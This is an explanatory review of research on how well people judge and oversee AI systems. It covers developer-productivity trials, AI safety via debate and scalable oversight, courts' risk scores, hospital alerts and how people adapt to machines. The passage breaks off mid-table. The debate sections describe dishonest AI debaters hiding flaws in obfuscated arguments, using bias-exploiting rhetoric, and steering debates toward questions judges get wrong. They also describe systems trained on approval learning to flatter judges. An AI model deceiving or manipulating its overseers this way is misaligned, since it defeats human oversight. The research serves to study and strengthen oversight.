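In all these experiments, researchers scored people's performance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research non-profit METR, shows that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be far off, though they are easier to collect. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers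 mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards they still believed that it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown estimate is uncertain because there were so few programmers (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% speedup they believed in. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that co-author Nate Rush said the study does not explain the gap between the programmers' beliefs and the measured times.

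The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and people who knew their projects extremely well, so models of programmers today should not include it. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is a more lasting warning about self-reports. Self-reports are still useful for predicting choices that depend on what people believe, such as whether a programmer will open the tool or pay for it, but researchers who want to know how long the work will take have to time it.

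METR's follow-up shows beliefs affecting behaviour in this way. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The researchers think AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but consider the figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it.

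Some programmers refused to join the trial. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. Holding back tasks can make AI seem less useful than it is. If AI halved the time for 40% of tasks and did not affect the rest, it would save 20% on average, assuming all tasks were equally long. But if programmers held back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment would show a saving of only 12.5%. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

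When its experiment ran into problems, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. It asked about the speed and value of their work separately, since AI can make it quick to build things that are hardly worth building. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

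Measuring the wrong outcome can be as misleading as asking people how much AI helps them. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 programmers in which AI agents raised the number of lines of code by 741% but the number of software releases by only 20%.

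## Can people judge AI answers well enough to supervise AI systems?

A person who accepts wrong advice from an AI system makes one bad decision, but if she is rating answers to train the system, her mistakes can affect how it answers everyone. Training on human approval can make answers more convincing without making them more correct, and the problem is worse when the system is better at the subject than the person judging it. *Scalable oversight* is research on how to supervise such systems. Many of its proposals give the judge help, and they work only if the judge can then tell right answers from wrong ones.

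### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a person. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and the person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. This is a zero-sum game, so the systems can learn it by self-play.

The hope behind debate is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Honesty would then be the best way to win, and a judge could reach correct answers that she could not have found alone. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell) gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, the judge has some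 evidence that there is no better objection to Bali, since a skilled debater would have raised it.

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate helps judges above some level of ability and harms those below it. Debate can correct a biased judge if she gives up her bias when a debater points it out. But if a judge accepts any evidence that fits what she already believes, the system that flatters her beliefs will win, and training will make it better at flattering them. Irving and Askell call this threshold an intuition and note that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

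Irving and Askell tried informal debates with people playing the part of the machines. In one debate, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who could not see it. Each player could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest player usually won by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But people find it hard to invent details quickly, and a machine might not, so Irving and Askell did not put much weight on this result. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't realized. They let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

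### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

OpenAI ran a longer series of trials with human debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the aim of the 2019 work as helping evaluators get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators do not know. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, they added a form of cross-examination that makes it harder for a debater to change what an earlier statement meant.

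In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a remaining problem called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often produce a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is false. Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that one of those must contain an error too. The judge then has no good way to tell the flawed argument from the sound one.

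Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who has time to check ten steps at random will find the error only 5% of the time, even if she never misjudges a step. Otherwise, she sees only correct steps, as she would in a sound argument, so better judges would not solve this problem.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. For example, an expert may be 90% confident because of long experience but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

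### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Later experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate a question about a science-fiction story that they could read and the judge could not. The judge had to choose between two answers. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one of the answers. Michael and colleagues had introduced this setup, called *consultancy*, in 2023.

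*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes both experiments. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human experts, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges did better than AI judges in every setup.

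*Confirmation bias* found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, which made the judges less accurate, but that more persuasive models in debates led judges to the truth more often. This supports the original hope for debate, at least for reading comprehension. Debaters in such experiments can quote from the hidden text, which gives the judge solid evidence. An advanced AI system's advantage might instead be better reasoning, which a quotation cannot demonstrate.

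### Debates between newer models

People also come to debates with opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong views. After a debate, these people were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

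*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, for both debaters. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, a judge might have to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only researched such aircraft and gave up. Each judge chose an answer, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

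The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultant group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise in the debate group was statistically significant, but that group happened to start below 50%, so its members would have improved to about 50% if they had ignored the debate and tossed coins. The two groups finished 9 percentage points apart, which could easily be due to chance with only about 100 judges per group. Even if the debate did help, 42% of judges were still wrong after hearing both sides.

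Judges had some idea of when they were right. Across this group and another that also discussed the debates, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were correct, compared with 74% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore train only on the confident verdicts, though this would leave out the questions that people find hardest.

The same debates had less consistent effects on AI judges than on people. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already answered most questions correctly before the debates, so they had less room to improve than people did.

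*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges regardless of the truth. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit known biases. This rhetoric shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, but it might be larger if AI systems trained to win learn to use such rhetoric more effectively.

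People judging the debates were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The average was about 52%, barely better than guessing. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of the gap may come from some stories being harder than others. If order does matter, researchers can reverse the speaking order for half the judges of each debate, which would cancel out the bias across the group.

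Judges who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. Perhaps telling all judges to look at the physical evidence would help them, or perhaps better judges look at it anyway. Liu and colleagues did not test such instructions.

Reading arguments for both sides can also help people notice an AI system's mistakes without clearly improving their overall accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who used it were right 71%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but their overall improvement was too small to distinguish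 from chance.

### Independent and shared errors

A majority vote can be more reliable than a single judge, as in the jury theorem described earlier. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

The table compares this with two other cases. In the first, judges share all their errors. The second is a mixture, in which 20% of questions mislead every judge and each judge is right 87.5% of the time on the rest.

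| Errors | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Mixed | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| All shared | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A single judge is right 70% of the time in every row, but two judges would both be wrong on 9% of questions if their errors were independent, about 21% in the mixed case and 30% if all errors were shared. Developers therefore cannot tell from individual accuracy alone whether more judges would help. Researchers need to have two or more people judge the same debates and count how often they make the same mistake.

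Carro and colleagues calculated how accurate groups of their human judges would have been if they had voted after a debate. The majority would have been right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. If individuals are right 61.3% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three should be right about 67% of the time. The simple vote was less accurate than that, possibly because people shared some errors, but there were too few groups to be sure. In the groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

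Panels of AI judges showed the risk of shared error more clearly. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Making three copies reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give in even when they were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges built from different models and given different personas. Carro and colleagues had instructed some judges to hold a false belief and others a true one, so the experiment does not show how often such models share errors naturally.

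### What proofs about debate assume

Theorists try to design debate rules under which honesty provably wins. Their proofs usually treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a function that returns a verdict on any simple question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, designed to avoid obfuscated arguments. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims. The other can either show that the original claim is too sensitive to small errors in the smaller ones or choose one of them to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

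Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them are and do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers can meet this description, so she is wrong about at least one-sixth of all papers. That is a quarter of those she counted in her favour:

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Bob can therefore pick one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a 25% chance of exposing a false statement. Under the rules, she could not win by saying that 50 of 99 papers supported her, because a single error could change the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

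Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules that use human judgment only as an oracle can do substantially better on the same problems. But the debate is only guaranteed to reach the conclusion implied by people's verdicts on the simple claims, which can be wrong if those verdicts are wrong.

Random errors are manageable. Suppose judges wrongly reject 5% of the papers that do support the claim, and wrongly accept 20% of those that don't. If Alice is honest, they will reject 5% of the papers that Bob picks. If she is lying about a quarter of them, they will reject

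0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 5% ≈ 24%

After 100 papers, Bob can expect about 24 rejections instead of 5, an obvious difference. But if every judge has the same blind spot and accepts the false papers as often as the true ones, the judges will reject 5% whether Alice is honest or not, and checking more papers will not help.

The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. This is a weaker assumption than that the judge is always right. The debater who attacks a claim may replace the judge's answers to up to that fraction of questions. The claim wins only if the argument for it still holds no matter which answers the debater replaces.

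This protects against shared errors, but a reader of the post pointed out that it can also defeat sound arguments. If ε is 1% and there are a million possible questions, the opponent can replace 10,000 answers. An argument that depends on only 200 answers might then lose even if it is sound.

The post itself points out that trained debaters could steer most debates towards the few questions that people get wrong, so an error rate measured on everyday questions may be far too low. Researchers can at least watch trained debaters to find out which questions they ask.

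### Measurements that theorists can use

Theorists need separate error rates for accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, as in the off-switch game. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes two related rates in its guarantees, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Experiments can measure such rates when researchers know the right answers. When they don't, they can have a team of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions and compare the experts' answers with the judges' ordinary verdicts. This would miss any errors that the experts share with the judges.

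Researchers can estimate how often judges share errors only if several people judge the same debate. Liu and colleagues' design allows this, since they planned for five people to judge each debate with manipulative rhetoric and 20 to judge each one without it. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* also includes the questions of whether weighting judges by confidence or letting them discuss their views improves the training signal, and whether small changes to a debate's inputs change its outcome.

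The hardest thing to measure is which questions judges will get wrong once AI systems have learned from their verdicts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that training will leave mainly the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. Carro et al. and Liu et al. told their models which side to argue and did not train them to win. Irving and Askell had warned that honest debaters might beat unpractised liars but lose to practised ones. To get an error rate that applies to training by debate, researchers would have to train debaters to persuade human judges and then test new judges on the resulting debates.

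## Do findings about people carry over to organisations and to later AI systems?

Many of the judges in debate experiments were paid volunteers who read a single debate. A developer would apply their error rates to employees who rate answers all day, first for the current system and later for next year's. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings, tasks and AI systems. A finding can fail to hold in a court or a hospital because people there have duties and incentives that a laboratory doesn't give them. It can also become outdated as people and AI systems change after the study ends.

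### Judges with risk scores

Many American courts give judges a *risk score*, a statistical prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. Most scoring tools are much simpler than chatbots, but courts have used them long enough for researchers to study how officials use a machine's advice over several years.

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider such a score when setting bail, and recommended that they not demand money from defendants with low or moderate scores. Within months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million cases, found that judges had returned to their previous habits. Even the early change in bail only slightly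 increased releases before trial, and both missed court dates and crimes before trial went up.

Judges could already see defendants' risk scores before 2011, when a law made them look at the scores and added a recommendation of leniency for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. If judges used advice only as information, the recommendation should have changed nothing. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to those for high-risk defendants. Some of the rise came from judges who had ignored the scores before the law. Albright estimated that judges had been using the scores in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near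 the cutoff.

Albright's explanation is that judges get less blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime if they can point to the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, although nobody measured blame directly. Elections provide separate evidence that incentives matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. A researcher who measured reliance in the month before an election would have had the wrong figure for most of the judge's term.

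Officials may also have goals that the algorithm leaves out. Virginia introduced risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore did pay attention to the score, but fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative received one, and judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores. Overall, the number of nonviolent offenders in jail or prison didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

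Age was much of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by 4. A modeller who assumed that judges wanted only to prevent crime would count this leniency as prediction error and expect better predictions to correct it.

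The same ambiguity affects other findings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The law limits the purpose of bail to getting defendants back to court and keeping the public safe, so it is harder to defend these overrides by appealing to other goals. Still, Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to influence bail decisions too. If it does, some of the apparent mistakes are deliberate.

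Virginia's tool for sex offenders had the opposite of its intended effect. It allowed judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and did not recommend shorter ones for anybody, but sentences for sex offenders fell on average. Perhaps a low score protected judges from public anger if they were lenient, much as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky.

Some officials don't use the advice at all. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a researcher's account of interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials about a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. Judges routinely ignored it and called it "useless" and "boring", and some did not know that their courtrooms were supposed to be using it. In a laboratory, the experimenter puts the advice on the participant's screen, so it can't go unused in this way.

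### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital software often warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* reports the reasons clinicians gave for dismissing these warnings. Some disagreed with the warning or were busy with something urgent. Others said that a colleague was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, or that they were not on the team responsible for that patient.

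In the hospital's records, each dismissal would look like a clinician rejecting advice, and rejecting correct advice if the patient did have sepsis. But the dismissal does no harm if a colleague has already started treatment. A modeller who estimated reliance from those records would underestimate how well clinicians recognise good advice. To avoid this, the records would have to show who was responsible for the patient and what that person already knew.

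The type of alert matters as well. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes how junior doctors in Australian cities respond to frequent warnings from older, rule-based software. The paper cautions that people might respond to AI-based alerts in the opposite way. Because these alerts are right more often, busy doctors might accept them automatically. A hospital that used the older evidence to prepare for doctors ignoring warnings would then be unprepared for this problem.

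Results also depend on how the organisation introduces the advice. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* distinguishes tools built into the clinical routine from those that only display an alert. In one study of more than 20,000 patients, software identified those who might benefit from a conversation about serious illness and prompted clinicians to have one. The share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

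Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a language-model assistant that checked their decisions and warned them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It adds that these gains required fitting the tool to the clinicians' work and actively encouraging them to use it. Penda had experience with this from an earlier system of simple reminders. Within a year of that system's introduction, clinicians' adherence to guidelines exceeded 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. A clinic that installed the same assistant without such support might get much smaller gains, even if its clinicians were just as skilled.

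### Laws that assume a capable overseer

Governments often require a person to review an algorithm's decisions. These policies rely on a model of people in which the reviewer notices and corrects the algorithm's errors. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies require.

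Green argues that the rules also do harm. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person is nominally in charge, and they let the agency and the software company avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. He would instead require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

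The court studies partly support Green. Most bail judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm, and Pennsylvania's judges never looked at their tool, so they could hardly correct it. But Virginia's judges did act as a check, if one thinks young offenders deserve leniency. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2024), following the tool strictly would have reduced the number of people incarcerated overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges' discretion was a safeguard or a defect depends on the purpose of the oversight, and a policy that doesn't specify that purpose can't be tested.

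Green describes organisations that shift blame onto the human reviewer, while the judges in Albright's study seem to have shifted it onto the recommendation. A model of an overseer therefore needs to include who will be held responsible for a mistake in the overseer's organisation.

### When individual behaviour does not add up

Even accurate data on every individual may not be enough to predict what a group will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with an example about riots, which also applies to office software. Suppose 100 employees can use an AI assistant. One will use it whatever the others do, another will start once one colleague uses it, another once two do, and so on up to 99. Each new user brings in the next, until all 100 use it. If the employee who needed one colleague is replaced by someone who needs two, only the first employee will use it, even though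 a survey of the two workforces would give nearly identical averages.

In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue that machines change group outcomes because they behave differently from people, because people treat them differently from other people, and because their presence can change how people treat each other. They call for a "new sociology of humans and machines" to study these effects. Data on one person using one machine cover only some of them.

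Some experiments with groups conflict with what a designer might expect from two-player games. When researchers added simple bots that sometimes acted at random to a network of people, the people solved a coordination problem faster, because the randomness helped the group move away from poor solutions. In another experiment, researchers trained bots on human behaviour, and groups that mixed these bots with people did worse than groups of only people or only bots. The bots imitated people but adapted more slowly. Training on human data can therefore help a machine cooperate with one partner, but the same machine may still make a group perform worse.

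People can also leave. On Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify scientific images, volunteers and an algorithm together identified possible supernovae better than either did alone, but fewer volunteers stayed. A model that assumed a constant supply of volunteers would not have predicted this loss, and with fewer volunteers the algorithm may eventually get worse too.

To find such effects, Tsvetkova and colleagues want experiments that compare human, machine and mixed networks, with some participants aware of the machines and others not. They also want field studies in online communities where bots are already common. Their review uses selected examples rather than a systematic search, and most of the machines in it follow simple rules. They make a good case that group effects exist, but the review doesn't show how large those effects will be with AI agents that can converse and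 plan.

### Turning interviews into models

Sloane and Moss argue in *AI's social sciences deficit* that AI researchers who do turn to social science take too narrow a view of it. They object to studying social problems only through quantitative research in abstract laboratory settings, because AI harms people in real life. They want researchers to use qualitative methods too, such as long interviews and observation of people at work.

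A modeller could reply that such findings are hard to use. A model of human behaviour has to give probabilities, and a judge's opinion that a risk score is boring can't be put into an equation. Twenty-three interviews are also too few to estimate how many judges across a state share that opinion.

This is a fair objection to using interviews as measurements. But interviews can show which quantities need measuring in the first place. In an experiment, the chance that someone follows the advice is just the chance that she accepts it. The Pennsylvania interviews suggest a different formula for courts:

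chance of following advice = chance of seeing it × chance of accepting it once seen

Suppose laboratory participants accept correct advice 34% of the time when it contradicts their first answer. If half of all judges never open the score, judges would accept such advice only 17% of the time, even if those who open it weigh it exactly as participants do. A model therefore needs a term for whether people look at the advice, and the sepsis interviews suggest another for whether the decision is the clinician's to make. Hospital records could supply the numbers for both terms, but researchers would know to collect them only after asking clinicians what they do.

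Grigoropoulou and Small (2022), in *The data revolution in social science needs qualitative research*, similarly argue that qualitative work can help researchers who use large data sets judge the quality of the data, design the analysis and interpret the results. The modeller's complaint is still partly right, because every workplace could add its own terms to the formula. At some point, running a trial in the workplace itself takes less work than listing everything that distinguishes it from a laboratory.

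### The Lucas critique

Findings from a realistic setting can still fail to hold later. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas warned governments against using patterns observed under one policy to predict the effects of another, an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but only while workers and firms did not expect the extra inflation. If a government let prices rise faster to create jobs, the new jobs would disappear once workers and firms expected the inflation and built it into wages and prices.

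An engineer may estimate a model of people with one AI system and use that model to design the next. But people respond partly to what they expect a system to do, so the new system can change the behaviour that the engineer measured. In Azaria's example, pedestrians start crossing highways because self-driving cars always stop for them.

Consider a programmer who reviews requests from a coding agent. Suppose that reading a request carefully takes time worth 10 cents and catches 90% of dangerous commands, while each dangerous command that gets through costs her $50. Reading is worth her time if

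(share of requests that are dangerous) × 0.9 × $50 > $0.10

which is true if more than one request in 450 is dangerous. With the current agent, one in 200 is, so she reads them all. The developer then releases an agent that makes dangerous requests a tenth as often.

| | Dangerous requests per million | Share she catches | Number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 5,000 | 90% | 500 |
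| Safer agent, if she keeps reading | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| Safer agent, after she adapts | 500 | 0% | 500 |

Now that only one request in 2,000 is dangerous, the reviewer has sensibly stopped reading the requests, so the damage would not fall. She is better off because she saves time, but the system is no safer. A developer who treated her 90% catch rate as a fixed fact about people would wrongly predict a tenfold fall in damage. The developer could have predicted the actual result with a model of *why* she reads.

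Real programmers don't calculate like this, and they might take months to notice that an agent has improved. So how quickly people adjust is as important as the behaviour they eventually settle into.

### People who adapt to machines

People sometimes change their behaviour because they know a machine is learning from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*) had people respond to offers in the ultimatum game and told some of them that their answers would train an AI to make offers. Those participants rejected more unfair offers, apparently to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would never face that AI themselves. They kept doing so in a later session, after the researchers told them the training was over.

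This is a problem for anyone who collects training data openly. The data would show how people behave when they are teaching an AI system, and a system trained on the data would predict that people turn down offers they would ordinarily accept. Collecting the data secretly would avoid the problem but deceive the participants.

Machines can also change people's judgement, and then learn from the result. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot asked people whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People answered "sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. An AI trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. When labels are noisy, a learning system can reduce its errors by favouring the more common label, which exaggerates a small bias. New participants who saw the AI's answers became more biased.

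The experiment covered one turn of this loop. If its output became the next system's training data, the bias could keep growing. Suppose people start 3 points from neutral, each AI multiplies their bias by five, and people then move a fifth of the way towards the AI. Their bias would be 5.4 points after one round and 9.7 after two. These rates might not stay constant, and people who could check the right answers would probably correct themselves. But an accurate measurement of the 3-point bias, taken before the AI arrived, would soon be out of date.

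How fast a machine adapts can also affect how people act. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people move a cursor for 25 seconds at a time to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's size also depended on a machine, which kept adjusting its action to reduce its own cost. The researchers changed only how fast the machine adjusted, using five settings in random order. People ended up close to the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly, and close to a *Stackelberg equilibrium* when it adapted fast. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player moves first and takes into account how the other will respond. People did better there than at the Nash equilibrium.

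A simpler game shows how this can happen. A person sets a dial to h, and a machine sets another dial to m and always tries to match her. Her cost is

(h − 1)² + 2m

If the machine is so slow that m seems fixed, she can reduce her cost by moving h to 1. When the machine eventually catches up, m becomes 1 and her cost is 2. If it matches her instantly, her cost is in effect (h − 1)² + 2h, which is lowest, at 1, when h is 0. In both cases she follows the same rule of trying a slightly different setting and keeping it if her cost falls.

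Isa and colleagues simulated a person who learned in roughly this way, and the simulated outcomes shifted between the two equilibria as the real ones had. If the simulated person had treated the machine's action as fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have moved the outcome. The simulation doesn't prove that people follow the rule, and each version of the experiment had only 30 participants. People's choices moved towards the Nash equilibrium when a display showed them how nearby cursor positions would change their cost if the machine stayed still.

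Usage data suggest that people also supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the rate among newcomers. But they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, instead of checking each step. A model based on newcomers would overestimate how often experienced users check individual requests and underestimate how often they interrupt. However, the figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so part of the difference could exist because cautious people gave up on the tool early.

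### Does the evidence expire too soon?

A sceptic could conclude that studying people is a waste of effort because the results will be out of date before anyone can use them. AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (2026) says that most laboratory studies last hours or weeks, while people use AI systems for months or years, and that a system may be fundamentally different a month after researchers study it. Bean and colleagues' medical chatbot study appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024, and METR's finding of a slowdown among programmers became outdated even faster.

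But an old measurement can be imprecise and still be far better than none. Suppose a survey of 400 people finds that half of them accept a certain kind of advice, with a typical sampling error of 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the true rate then wanders at random, by about 5 points in a typical year. After t years, the typical error is

√(2.5² + 5² × t)

or about 5.6 points after one year and 10.3 after four. If an engineer without data would typically be wrong by 20 points, the survey would remain the better guide for more than 15 years.

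Sudden changes are more dangerous than gradual drift. When Anthropic announced that it was replacing permission requests with an automated check by default, it also reported that users approve 97% of those requests. Once users accepted the new default, that figure no longer applied to them, however carefully the company had measured it. The formula above does not account for such changes, because it assumes that people are still making the same kind of decision.

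Findings about comparisons and directions have sometimes held up longer than exact numbers. The main results of Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, for example, held up in their 2026 review. Judges gradually stopped following risk scores in both Kentucky and Virginia, although the states used different tools for different decisions. An engineer could reasonably expect officials who are free to ignore a new advisory tool to follow it less over time, but couldn't say how fast the change would happen. The sceptic is therefore mostly right that exact rates don't carry over to a particular product, but this objection mostly fails for comparisons and directions.

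### Telling drift from mechanism

A *parameter* is a number that researchers estimate from behaviour, such as the programmer's 90% catch rate for dangerous commands. A *mechanism* is the process that produces the number and determines how it changes in new conditions. Here the mechanism is the programmer's habit of reading commands only when it seems worth the time, which predicts both the 90% and the later 0%. Lucas proposed building models from things that a new policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences, and using them to work out how people would behave under each policy.

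A researcher can't tell from a single measurement which of the two they have found. Repeating the same measurement on new people after every major release would show whether the result is changing, but not why, because the public gains experience while the systems improve.

Researchers can observe learning directly by following the same people for months. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) recommend studying whole sequences of interaction instead of isolated judgements. They describe a developer who trusts a coding assistant, becomes cautious after it makes mistakes, and relaxes again when it proves reliable. Two measurements could show the same level of trust and miss the changes between them. AIhub's article suggests combining automatic records of such interactions with interviews and diaries, which could help explain the changes. But if the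 company updates the assistant partway through, a long study has the same difficulty as repeated surveys.

Researchers can solve this by varying the AI system within the study. Suppose they randomly give the old or the new version of a system to both newcomers and experienced users, and record how often each group accepts wrong advice:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 50% | 40% |
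| Experienced users | 35% | 25% |

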